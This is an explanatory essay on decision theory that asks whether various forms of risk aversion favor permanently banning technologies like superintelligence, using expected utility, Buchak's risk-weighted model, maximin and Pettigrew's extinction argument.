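# Does risk aversion favor giving up technologies that could end in catastrophe?

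## The choice and the kinds of risk aversion

Permanent relinquishment, or a permanent ban, is a lasting decision, kept by everyone, never to build or use a given technology. Such bans are proposed for technologies that might make possible a flourishing future, meaning a long and very good one, or might end humanity. A ban leaves a restrained civilization, in which people survive without the technology or the good it might have brought. Whether to build or to ban is a problem for decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, and the answer depends partly on the chooser's attitude to risk. Although a ban seems the cautious option, philosophers disagree about whether risk aversion favors it, partly because "risk aversion" is a name for several different attitudes.

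The word "relinquishment" entered the debate through Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, who wrote in Wired (2000) about the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy feared that products of these fields could copy themselves, and that companies seeking profit would develop them faster than anyone could control them. He considered having humanity spread into space, but most people would stay behind. He also considered shields, such as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, but thought they would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He concluded that the only realistic course was "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". As precedents, he cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 on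 biological and chemical weapons.

Joy quoted two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Joy's case also depends on his view that we would lose rather little by giving up these technologies, because "there is a limit to our material needs". Someone who expects the technologies to bring a vast and wonderful future could accept both estimates and still reject his conclusion.

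Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, has revived the idea. In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported on a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the full wording, which calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The halt could therefore end, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Other proposals go further. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a treaty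 clause that forbids each party to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means" and contains no condition for lifting the prohibition.

The best-known argument for a treaty banning superintelligence is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its central claim is that building superintelligence causes catastrophe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that justifying a ban also requires showing that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that the world needs it now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes its own treaty, admits that the plan "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and notes that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10% rather than near certainty. For anyone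 who shares that estimate, it matters a good deal how much the ban gives up.

### A model of the choice

Let extinction have the value 0 and the flourishing future the value 1. The restrained civilization lies somewhere between them, at a value g. Fixing the two ends at 0 and 1 loses nothing, for the same reason that a thermometer works equally well in Celsius and Fahrenheit; all that counts is how far up the scale the restrained civilization sits. Building the technology leads to extinction with probability p and to the flourishing future with probability 1 − p. A ban yields g for certain. The expected utility of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed:

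Build: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

Ban: g

A risk-neutral chooser ranks options by expected value and nothing else, and so builds whenever 1 − p is larger than g. The two options are equally good at the break-even probability

p* = 1 − g

If a restrained civilization is half as good as a flourishing one, g is 0.5 and the break-even probability is 50%. If it is one hundredth as good, g is 0.01 and the break-even probability is 99%. With g at 0.01, a risk-neutral chooser would build the technology despite a 98% chance of human extinction. Many people will suspect that either the rule or the value of g is wrong.

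However, very low values of g follow quite naturally from total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare in it, counting possible future people fully. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) assigns illustrative values of 10^19 units to a happy future with ten billion people alive at any time for a billion years, and 10^11 units to a middling future. If a restrained civilization were as good as that middling future, g would be about one in a hundred million, and the break-even probability would be 99.999999%.

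The 10% estimate, at the other end of the scale, puts p at 0.1. A risk-neutral chooser then prefers the ban only if g is above 0.9, meaning that humanity can still have more than nine tenths of everything worth having if it gives up the technology. Joy seems to have believed something like this. So a person can argue for a ban by claiming that p is high or that g is high, and the two claims need quite different evidence.

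The model makes three simplifications that matter. It treats the outcome of a ban as certain, although a ban can fail, and a civilization that gives up the technology could still die out from some other cause. Its worst outcome is extinction, so it leaves out futures in which humanity survives for a very long time but most lives are worse than no life. It also assumes that p is a single number and that the chooser knows it.

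### What "risk-averse" can mean

A standard definition of risk aversion fits nearly every use of the term. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call a person risk-averse with respect to some quantity if she prefers a sure amount of it to a gamble with the same average. Someone who would rather have $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150 is risk-averse with respect to money. The definition doesn't specify the quantity or why she prefers the sure amount, and the kinds of risk aversion differ in these two respects.

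One reason for the preference is diminishing value, also called concave utility, which means that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person who loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. She prefers one cup to a coin-flip between none and two, because the second cup is worth nothing to her. Economists measure how fast value diminishes by its curvature, usually written gamma. Gamma is 0 if value does not diminish, and 1 if each doubling of the good adds the same amount of value. A person whose risk aversion comes from diminishing value can still maximize expected utility. In the model of the ban, diminishing value raises g. Suppose a restrained civilization contains 1% of the welfare of a flourishing one. If value is proportional to total welfare,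 g is 0.01. If value rises with the square root of total welfare (a gamma of 0.5), g is 0.1, and the break-even probability drops from 99% to 90%.

Diminishing value does not explain all caution. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that it gives absurd results when used as the only explanation. A person who maximizes expected utility and would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she is, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the one-cup drinker with another person, who enjoys each of the first several cups as much as the one before but still takes one sure cup over the coin-flip, because she wants a very good prospect before she will give up a guaranteed minimum.

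#### Extra weight on worse outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak built a decision rule for people like this second drinker, risk-weighted expected utility (REU). It keeps the probabilities and the values of the outcomes as they are and adds a risk function, r, which turns a probability into a weight. Take a gamble with a worse outcome of value u₁ and a better one of value u₂, where q is the probability of the better one. Then

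REU = u₁ + r(q) × (u₂ − u₁)

With three outcomes, ordered from worst (u₁) to best (u₃) and with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃,

REU = u₁ + r(q₂ + q₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(q₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes the calculation in words. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, since the chooser will do at least that well. It then adds the improvement from the worst outcome to the next one up, weighted by r applied to the probability of getting that next outcome or better. It adds each further improvement in the same way, up to the best outcome.

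The function r must start at 0, end at 1 and rise in between. If r(x) = x, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. A convenient family is r(x) = x^k, where k = 1 is risk-neutral and a larger k is more risk-averse. Consider a gamble with a quarter chance of 0, a half chance of 50 and a quarter chance of 100. Its expected utility is 50. With k = 2, the weights are 0.75² = 0.5625 on the step from 0 to 50 and 0.25² = 0.0625 on the step from 50 to 100, so the REU is 31.25. Compared with expected utility, the weight on the best outcome falls from 25% to about 6%, the weight on the worst rises from 25% to about 44%, and the weight on the middle one stays at 50%.

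Pettigrew's own example is a birdwatcher named Sheila, who gets exactly the same pleasure from every new species, so diminishing value plays no part. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. Expected utility favors the gamble by 50 to 49. Under REU the gamble is worth r(1/2) × 100, so she takes the sure 49 if r(1/2) is below 0.49, which requires k above about 1.03. This very slight aversion is enough partly because the options are so close. An earlier version, in Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), offers 10 species for sure or a 60% chance of 20, and there k has to exceed about 1.36 for her to take the sure 10. At k = 1.5, an even chance of 100 species is worth about as much as 35 for sure.

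Building a dangerous technology is an all-or-nothing gamble like Sheila's. Under REU it is worth r(1 − p), while a risk-neutral chooser would value it at 1 − p. Whether it is rational to weight outcomes this way is disputed.

#### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Decision theorists usually discuss it for cases where the chooser has no idea how likely any outcome is, but people sometimes apply it to ordinary risks too. In the model of the ban, the worst result of building is 0 and the worst result of a ban is g, so maximin favors the ban whenever g and p are above 0, however small they are. Joy recounts that before the first atomic test, physicists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Under maximin, that chance alone would have ruled out the test, as long as calling it off could not lead to anything equally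 bad. As k grows, REU approaches maximin without reaching it. According to Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Buchak allows that maximin could count as an extreme form of risk sensitivity, but only by giving up her idea that every possible improvement should count for something. Easwaran's solution is to let the weight on the worst outcome become infinite.

#### Ambiguity aversion

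Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown. The standard illustration, from Daniel Ellsberg, is an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate of the proportions fits both choices. The first makes sense only if fewer than a third of the balls are black, and the second only if fewer than a third are yellow, but black and yellow together make up two thirds. One rule that fits both choices, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to calculate each option's expected utility under every probability estimate one takes seriously, then choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

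Applying this rule to the ban can change the answer a good deal. Suppose credible estimates of p run from 10% to 50% and g is 0.6. At 10%, a risk-neutral chooser would build, since building is worth 0.9 and the ban 0.6. The ambiguity-averse chooser values building at its lowest possible value, 0.5, and prefers the ban. This result depends on the ban having a known value, and it is far from obvious that anyone knows the value of a restrained civilization better than they know p.

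#### Difference-making risk aversion

Difference-making risk aversion is a dislike of the risk that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm. Greaves and colleagues describe Evie, who has $1,000 to give away and believes that preventing human extinction is extraordinarily valuable. The chance that her money makes the difference may be one in a trillion trillion, while a health charity would do a modest amount of good with a far higher probability. People in Evie's position often choose the health charity and cite risk as their reason. That reason holds only if they mean the risk that their own gift achieves nothing, because the world's risk of extinction is almost exactly the same whatever they do. Greaves told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that this is not what people normally mean by risk aversion. Aversion to risk in how good the world turns out to be is a separate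 attitude, and Greaves and colleagues say only that it "can go either way" for work on preventing extinction.

Someone who is averse to making no difference might think that humanity ought to give up the technology permanently and still refuse to spend a year campaigning for a ban, since one more campaigner will almost certainly change nothing. Her aversion bears on how she should spend the year, but not on whether humanity should build the technology.

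#### Risk aversion without pessimism

Under REU, risk aversion is separate from expecting the worst. Sheila thinks the migration is as likely to have started as not. Raising k leaves that belief unchanged but changes how much weight she gives the good half of the possibilities when she evaluates her options. In Buchak's theory, if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, one can recover from them a single set of probabilities, a single risk function and a single scale of values, each distinct from the others.

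Suppose two people agree that g is 0.6. The optimist puts the chance of extinction at 20% and has a k of 3, so she values building at 0.8³, or about 0.51, and wants the ban. The pessimist puts the chance at 35% and is risk-neutral, so he values building at 0.65 and wants to go ahead. If new evidence lowered his estimate to 20%, he would favor building more strongly.

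## The view that risk aversion favors giving the technology up

On this view, a ban secures a decent outcome, the restrained civilization, while building the technology stakes that outcome and everything else on a single event. Someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight can therefore refuse the gamble even if it has the higher expected value and she thinks the technology will probably turn out well.

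Attitudes to risk matter more in choices about dangerous technologies than in most others. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a coin flip for ten dollars or nothing with a sure four dollars. Two people who face that choice once may reasonably decide differently. If they face it hundreds of times, both will take the flips unless their attitudes are wildly different, because their winnings will almost certainly average close to five dollars a flip. Buchak adds that attitudes also matter more when the worst outcome is much worse than the others. A civilization that loses its bet on a dangerous technology cannot bet again, so it cannot count on later wins to make up for the loss.

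### The break-even probability under REU

Under REU, building is worth r(1 − p), which is (1 − p)^k when r(x) = x^k, and the ban is worth g. The options are equally good when (1 − p)^k = g. Taking the k-th root of both sides gives 1 − p = g^(1/k), so the break-even probability is

p* = 1 − g^(1/k)

When k = 1, this gives the risk-neutral result, 1 − g. Buchak suggests that a reasonable person might care five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, but not much more, though she warns that her numbers are very speculative. Mogensen translates this limit into r(1/2) = 1/6, which puts the upper limit on k at about 2.585. Each figure below is the chance of extinction above which the chooser prefers the ban. The figures were calculated from the formula for this report and are not published estimates.

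| Value of a restrained civilization (g) | k = 1 (risk-neutral) | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 2.585 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 37% | 29% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 95.4% | 90% | 83% |
| One in a million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The break-even must fall from left to right in every row, because g lies between 0 and 1, and the root of such a number is larger than the number itself. So in this model a risk-averse chooser is never more willing to build than a risk-neutral one who agrees with her about p and g. When a restrained civilization is half as good as a flourishing one, the strongest risk aversion that Buchak thinks reasonable cuts the tolerable risk of extinction by about half.

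The bottom row supports the view much less. When g is one in a million, a risk-neutral chooser builds the technology if the chance of success is better than one in a million. A chooser with a k of 2 requires better than one in a thousand, so she would still build it at a 99.8% chance of human extinction. For her break-even chance of extinction to fall to 10%, k would have to be about 131, which would give nearly three quarters of the weight to the worst 1% of outcomes. Unless there is a limit to how good a future can be, reasonable risk aversion of this kind does not justify banning a technology with an astronomical upside.

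The formula also shows how good a restrained civilization has to be, for a given danger, to favor giving the technology up. At a 10% chance of extinction, g must be above 0.9 for a risk-neutral person but only above about 0.76 at k = 2.585. Someone who thinks humanity could have four fifths of everything worth having without the technology would therefore build it if she were risk-neutral and support a ban if she were as cautious as Buchak allows.

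Buchak's own application, to climate policy, has the same structure. An "industrious" policy of unlimited emissions carries a 5% chance of six degrees of warming, worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise gives them 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance to 1% but gives them 0 if the warming doesn't happen. Expected utility favors the industrious policy, which comes to −25, over the precautionary one, which comes to −100. With a k of 2.5, which puts 12% of the weight on the worst 5% of outcomes, the industrious policy is worth about −764 and the precautionary one about −248. Buchak holds that we should choose as though future people had a very cautious attitude to risk, since we don't know their real one, so she recommends precaution.

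With her numbers, however, precaution gives up little. On a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, the ordinary result of the precautionary policy is about 0.95. A permanent ban on a technology resembles this case only if it gives up similarly little. People who think the ban gives up much more, but still want it at modest levels of danger, need a different decision rule.

### Maximin and the precautionary principle

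*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* justifies special attention to the worst case by appeal to either risk-weighting like that in REU or ambiguity aversion. Maximin is the most extreme form of concern with bad outcomes, so it favors the ban at any p above zero, whether g is 0.5 or one in a million.

Maximin requires more caution than almost anyone accepts in ordinary life. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker who has to choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, which she can take only by flying there the next day. The plane might crash, so under maximin she should stay in New York. Buchak also rejects maximin. She thinks a reasonable person aims both to keep bad outcomes from being too bad and to have a chance of very good ones, and maximin gives the second aim no weight.

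Defenders of maximin reply that it is a rule for special circumstances. The debate over what those are belongs to the literature on the precautionary principle, the idea that we should guard against serious harm before we have proof of it. One weak version, among many, is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, points out that this is compatible with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so it gives no independent support to a ban that might prevent a flourishing future. A European conference on the seas adopted a much stronger version in 1994, which holds that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety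 is sufficient to stop it. Anyone who accepts this version should want to ban every technology that might end humanity, however great its promise.

#### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a position between these two in 2006. He defends maximin as a precautionary principle, but only where four conditions hold, three of which he took from John Rawls. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) observe in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that philosophers increasingly advocate a principle of this kind, limited to catastrophes. A permanent ban meets some of Gardiner's conditions much more easily than others.

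Gardiner would apply maximin only when decision-makers lack information about probabilities or have good reason to discount it heavily. A technology without precedent seems to qualify, since nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate the probability of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares can't appeal to this condition, because they hold that building superintelligence would cause catastrophe, which is a claim to know a good deal about that probability. If they are right, they don't need maximin to justify a ban. The first atomic test doesn't meet the condition either, because the physicists had estimated that the chance of destroying the world was tiny.

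The outcomes must also be realistic. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, the one point on which all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree is that far-fetched harms do not justify precaution. An outcome to which many experts give a chance of around 10% is surely realistic enough. It is less clear whether more speculative dangers are, so the principle might or might not support banning a technology whose danger rests on a single untested theory. Clarke notes that Gardiner himself admits he has no principled way to separate realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones.

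Another condition is that the rejected options have outcomes one can hardly accept. Extinction is such an outcome if anything is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds the requirement that the minimum that maximin guarantees must itself be acceptable. Most people would probably accept a civilization roughly like the present one that lasts a long time. But a ban may not guarantee that, because humanity would still face other dangers after giving up one technology.

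The troublesome condition is that the decision-makers "care relatively little for potential gains" above the guaranteed minimum. Joy probably met it, because he believed that our material needs have a limit. Someone who thinks a restrained civilization has a millionth of the value of a flourishing one clearly does not. Gardiner's everyday example of sensible precaution is buying insurance, where the buyer gives up a small premium to avoid a disaster. At g = 0.5, a permanent ban is like insurance with a premium of half the insured value.

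Clarke considers this the most limiting of the four conditions, and illustrates why with the dispute over genetically modified crops. Supporters say the crops could give the world a secure food supply. Opponents reply that they won't, or that we could achieve it by other means. Gardiner interprets these replies as claims that the gains matter little. Clarke finds that implausible, because people who argue at such length that the crops won't feed the world evidently care a great deal about feeding it. The same applies to a ban. "The technology won't bring a flourishing future" and "we can reach one without it" are both good arguments for giving the technology up, but they concern p and g and don't show that anyone is indifferent to a flourishing future.

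The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Jonathan Aldred with a different reading of the condition that avoids this difficulty. On this reading, some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, so a person may care very much about the flourishing future and still refuse to accept any realistic chance of extinction to get it. The position is coherent, but it gives up the single scale from 0 to 1. Its defenders also have to explain why no gain can outweigh extinction when ordinary benefits can outweigh the individual deaths we risk every day.

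If we keep the single scale, maximin adds little where the condition holds. Caring little about the gains means that g is close to 1. At g = 0.95, a risk-neutral chooser already favors the ban if the chance of extinction is above 5%, and a chooser at Buchak's limit favors it above 2%. Maximin changes the answer only when the chance is below these thresholds, where it is hardest to be sure that the danger is realistic.

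*There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule of precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. If that is right, a ban that fails his test may still be reasonable, but its defenders cannot derive it from a general rule, as they had hoped to.

#### Catastrophic harm and regret

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes strong precautionary principles, but in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) he argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses; politicians delay when the costs of precaution come now and the benefits come much later; and risk, where we know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty,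 where we don't.

Two of these grounds concern mistakes, which a careful risk-neutral planner would correct without giving bad outcomes extra weight. These two grounds also apply less clearly to a permanent ban than to cutting emissions. If people underrate enormous expected losses, they may underrate the loss of a billion-year future just as badly as the danger of extinction. The remaining ground, the distinction between risk and uncertainty, does not always favor the ban either.

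Minimax regret is another rule for choosing without probabilities, and it favors building for many values of g. The regret of an option is the difference between its result and the best result one could have had, given how the world turned out. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Banning a technology that would have been safe causes a regret of 1 − g, and building one that proves fatal causes a regret of g, so the rule favors the ban only when g is above 0.5. At g = 0.01, it favors building however likely catastrophe is, because the largest possible regret from building is a hundredth of the value at stake. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret to maximin as a precautionary rule because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst case, as maximin does. Buchak objects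 that minimax regret ignores every regret except the largest, much as maximin ignores every outcome except the worst.

### When the probability is unknown

Ambiguity aversion provides a less extreme argument for the view. Suppose that the ban is worth g = 0.5 and that a chooser knows only that the chance of extinction from building lies between 5% and 60%. Building is worth 0.95 if the chance is 5% and 0.4 if it is 60%. If she judges each option by its lowest expected utility, she prefers the ban, 0.5 to 0.4. If she instead uses the midpoint of the range, 32.5%, building is worth 0.675, so she builds.

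A chooser can also take a weighted average of the two ends of the range. The ban then wins in this example only if the most pessimistic estimate gets more than about 82% of the weight, so a mild dislike of ambiguity isn't enough. At the midpoint estimate, mild risk aversion (a k of about 1.8) is sufficient for the ban, even without any dislike of ambiguity. Someone with both attitudes would lean toward the worse estimates and also give the worse outcome more weight under each of them.

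The worst-case rule makes the answer depend entirely on the highest estimate of the risk that counts as credible. If that estimate were 45% instead of 60%, building would be worth at least 0.55, and even the ambiguity-averse chooser would build. The rule also stops favoring the ban when the upside is vast. At g = 0.01, with the highest estimate still 60%, building has a lowest expected utility of 0.4, forty times the value of the ban.

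Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, raises a more basic objection. He agrees with critics that existing theories have not shown ambiguity aversion to be a rational response to unknown probabilities, and he proposes that a rational chooser should aim at robustness instead. On that approach, unknown odds alone would not count against building. A supporter of the ban would have to argue that its result is tolerable under every credible estimate, which is true in the model because the ban has a fixed value there.

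Buchak observes that people who disagree about the probability of a disaster may still all recommend precaution, provided they agree that it is above some threshold. If estimates of p again range from 5% to 60%, but g is 0.9, the break-even probability at k = 2.585 is about 4%. Every estimate in the range then supports the ban, so a chooser this risk-averse doesn't need to know which one is right. For a risk-neutral chooser the break-even is 10%, so estimates below that favor keeping the technology and estimates above it favor the ban.

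### The argument from repeated bets

*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* describes a tradition in decision theory that treats "Live to fight another day" as a principle of rational choice. Gamblers have a precise version of this principle. If a bettor with a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet stakes everything every time, her expected wealth grows by 20% a bet and reaches about six times its starting level after ten bets. But all of that expected wealth comes from the 0.6% chance that she wins all ten bets, and otherwise she is left with nothing.

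Betting according to the Kelly criterion makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For this bet, that means staking 20% of one's wealth each time. The typical gain is only about 2% a bet, but the bettor never loses everything, and over a long enough run she will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who stakes everything each time.

A civilization that keeps risking extinction is unlikely to survive. If each of a series of technologies carries a 10% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving seven of them is less than half, and the chance of surviving 44 is below 1%. Repetition makes Buchak's coin-flips safer, unlike these all-or-nothing gambles, because each flip adds to a total that no later flip can take away.

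Part of this argument follows from probability alone, so a risk-neutral chooser should accept it too. Suppose that the flourishing future requires a run of technologies, each with a 10% chance of extinction, and that g is 0.5. A risk-neutral chooser will accept up to six. A chooser with a k of 2 will accept only three. Risk aversion strengthens the argument, but the argument depends mostly on the accumulating danger.

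The argument is weaker against a single technology than against a habit of gambling on dangerous ones. If one success would bring the flourishing future and remove the need for further gambles, as the simple model assumes, the danger does not accumulate over time. A defender of the ban can answer that people always say this about the latest technology, and that a civilization willing to take one gamble will probably find reasons to take the next.

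Kelly betting doesn't support a permanent ban either, because a Kelly bettor with favorable odds always stakes something, and a ban means staking nothing. The closest analogy in technology would be to proceed in small steps, each risking only a loss that people could recover from. Supporters of a ban would have to reply that some technologies can't be developed in small steps, because even the first working example could kill everyone. That is an empirical claim, and it may be true of some technologies and not others.

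The Kelly criterion maximizes expected utility for someone whose utility rises with the logarithm of her wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same to her. A bettor who values every dollar equally maximizes her expected utility by staking everything every time, though she knows this will almost certainly ruin her. Even if this shows that nobody should value money that way, it doesn't follow that a civilization's welfare should be measured on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, losing everything is infinitely bad, so the chooser refuses any chance of it, however small, and makes the same decisions about extinction as she would under maximin.

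### Whether precaution forbids the ban as well

The best-known objection to strong precautionary principles is that anyone who applied them consistently could do nothing. Clarke describes two forms of this objection. The philosopher Neil Manson argues that precautions carry their own risks. In his example, deep cuts in carbon emissions might cause an economic depression, which might bring down a democracy. Sunstein argues that withholding something can also do harm, because people lose its benefits. A regulator who delays a new drug for years of testing lets patients die if the drug turns out to work. Both forms apply to a ban on a powerful technology, which might be dangerous to enforce and might deny people cures or wealth they badly need.

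One response is that nobody holds the principle the objection targets. Most formulations apply only to severe harm, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites case studies in which the dangers of acting and of not acting were far from equal. This response helps in many cases, but it is enough to defend the ban only if the ban itself carries no severe danger.

John Weckert and Jim Moor try to break the tie by appealing to duties. In moral philosophy, a duty not to cause harm usually outweighs a duty to provide benefits. They argue that building the technology would violate the first duty if it killed everyone, while banning it would at worst violate the second, so the ban is the better choice. Clarke replies that the ranking isn't absolute. If a confused bystander is about to set off a bomb by accident, it seems right to knock him out with a rock to save the crowd. It takes judgment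 to decide how large a benefit must be to outweigh a chance of harm, and the benefit in this case might be a good life for trillions of people. The ranking also doesn't settle the question if the ban itself causes serious harm, because then both choices could violate the duty not to cause harm.

A better solution is to compare the options. Clarke explains that people fall into the paradox because they apply the strong principle to one proposal at a time and find a reason to reject each. Maximin and REU both rank the available options, so they always permit at least one, and the objection fails against either form of the view. But supporters of the view must then compare the ban with building the technology, which commits them to two assumptions about the ban.

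The first is that losing the flourishing future is a much smaller loss than extinction. Catriona McKinnon's argument for precaution on climate change has a similar structure: unnecessary precautions waste money, while failing to take necessary ones may make survival on Earth very difficult or impossible. But if a permanent ban proves unnecessary, humanity loses the flourishing future, and some people who worry about extinction would count that loss as a catastrophe. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, describes the worst case to avoid as one in which the possibility for flourishing is "severely curtailed" or large amounts of suffering persist. A civilization that permanently bans the technology could fit that description.

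The second assumption is that a ban keeps humanity away from the worst outcome. For maximin to favor a ban, this must be strictly true. If humanity could still die out under a ban, however improbably, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. An REU chooser can still favor a ban that leaves some danger, as long as building is sufficiently more dangerous, but she then has to estimate both dangers and can no longer treat the ban as a sure thing.

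## The view that risk aversion counts against preventing extinction

A very long future in which most lives are worse than no life would be worse than extinction. Humanity can end up there only if it survives, so survival carries its own risk, even when it comes from giving up a dangerous technology. Someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight therefore has a reason to worry about survival as well as extinction, and a ban may not be the cautious choice.

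Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, reports that Buchak applied risk-weighted expected utility (REU) to extinction in a 2019 lecture. She concluded that morality requires us to spend a fixed sum on averting extinction rather than on improving the health of people alive today. She also concluded that we should choose better health today over a higher chance of a wonderful long-term future. Both conclusions are natural when no outcome considered is worse than extinction. Pettigrew adds a long miserable future to the outcomes, applies the same rule, and finds that a moderately risk-averse person should prefer hastening extinction to preventing it.

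This argument, whose final version appeared in the journal The Monist in 2024, targets longtermism, the view that the most urgent global priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to improve the lives in it. Longtermists usually argue that money spent on these aims does more expected good than money spent on anything else. Pettigrew accepts their account of which outcomes are good and agrees that the best acts are those with the best results. He rejects only the further claim that we should therefore maximize expected value. He argues that a theory of the good tells us what to aim at but leaves open how to choose the means when we don't know what will happen.

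### Why preventing extinction raises the chance of misery

Part of the reason is that lowering the probability of extinction raises the probability of futures in which humanity survives, and some of those are miserable. Pettigrew adds that the work of preventing extinction can itself be dangerous. Virologists make viruses more transmissible or deadly to prepare vaccines against mutations that might arise in nature. Somebody could obtain such a virus and use it to hold whole societies to ransom. Researchers who imagine the most devastating uses of AI or nuclear technology, in order to guard against them, may likewise write blueprints for people who want to carry them out.

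Longtermists assume that their work raises the chance of a long happy future by more than it raises the chance of a miserable one. Human well-being has increased greatly over the past thousand years, and they expect the trend to continue. They also try to improve the future, not only to make sure there is one. Pettigrew grants the assumption, which makes his result more surprising. In his model a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, and a risk-averse chooser still prefers extinction to survival.

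### Four futures and two charities

The long happy future has a value of 10^19, measured in years of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. Pettigrew assumes that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so a miserable future of the same size has a value of −10^19.

| Future | What happens | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | Humanity lasts a billion years and nearly everyone has a superb life | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
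| Middling | Humanity lasts as long with mediocre lives on average, or lives better for a shorter time | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, with mediocre lives until then | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | Humanity lasts a billion years and nearly everyone lives in unremitting pain | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor with a large sum can keep it or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which works toward a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The other three futures gain or lose probability in proportion to what they already had, so a gift to the Happy Future Fund makes each about one part in 99,000 more likely, and a gift to the Quiet End Foundation makes each less likely by the same fraction.

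For a risk-neutral donor, the long happy future adds 10^14 units to the expected value of survival (10^19 × 1 in 100,000), the middling future adds about 10^11, and the long miserable one subtracts 10^12. The total is about 99 trillion units. A gift to the Happy Future Fund adds one part in 99,000 of that, or about a billion units, equivalent to a billion superb years of life. Pettigrew compares this with using the same money to save a hundred children under five from a fatal illness, which would add only about 7,000 years of life at a lower level of well-being. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation loses about a billion units, so expected utility ranks the Happy Future Fund first, doing nothing second and the Quiet End Foundation last.

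When the donor uses REU with k = 1.5, the order reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first and the Happy Future Fund last. This value of k is moderate, well below Buchak's limit of about 2.585.

### How the reversal works

Call the probability of the long happy future p and that of the long miserable future s. (In the simpler model of the ban, p stood for the chance of extinction.) Under REU, the worst outcome gets whatever weight is left over once r has transformed the chance of doing better than that:

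Weight on the long miserable future = 1 − (1 − s)^k, or about k × s when s is tiny

The best outcome gets r applied to its own probability:

Weight on the long happy future = p^k

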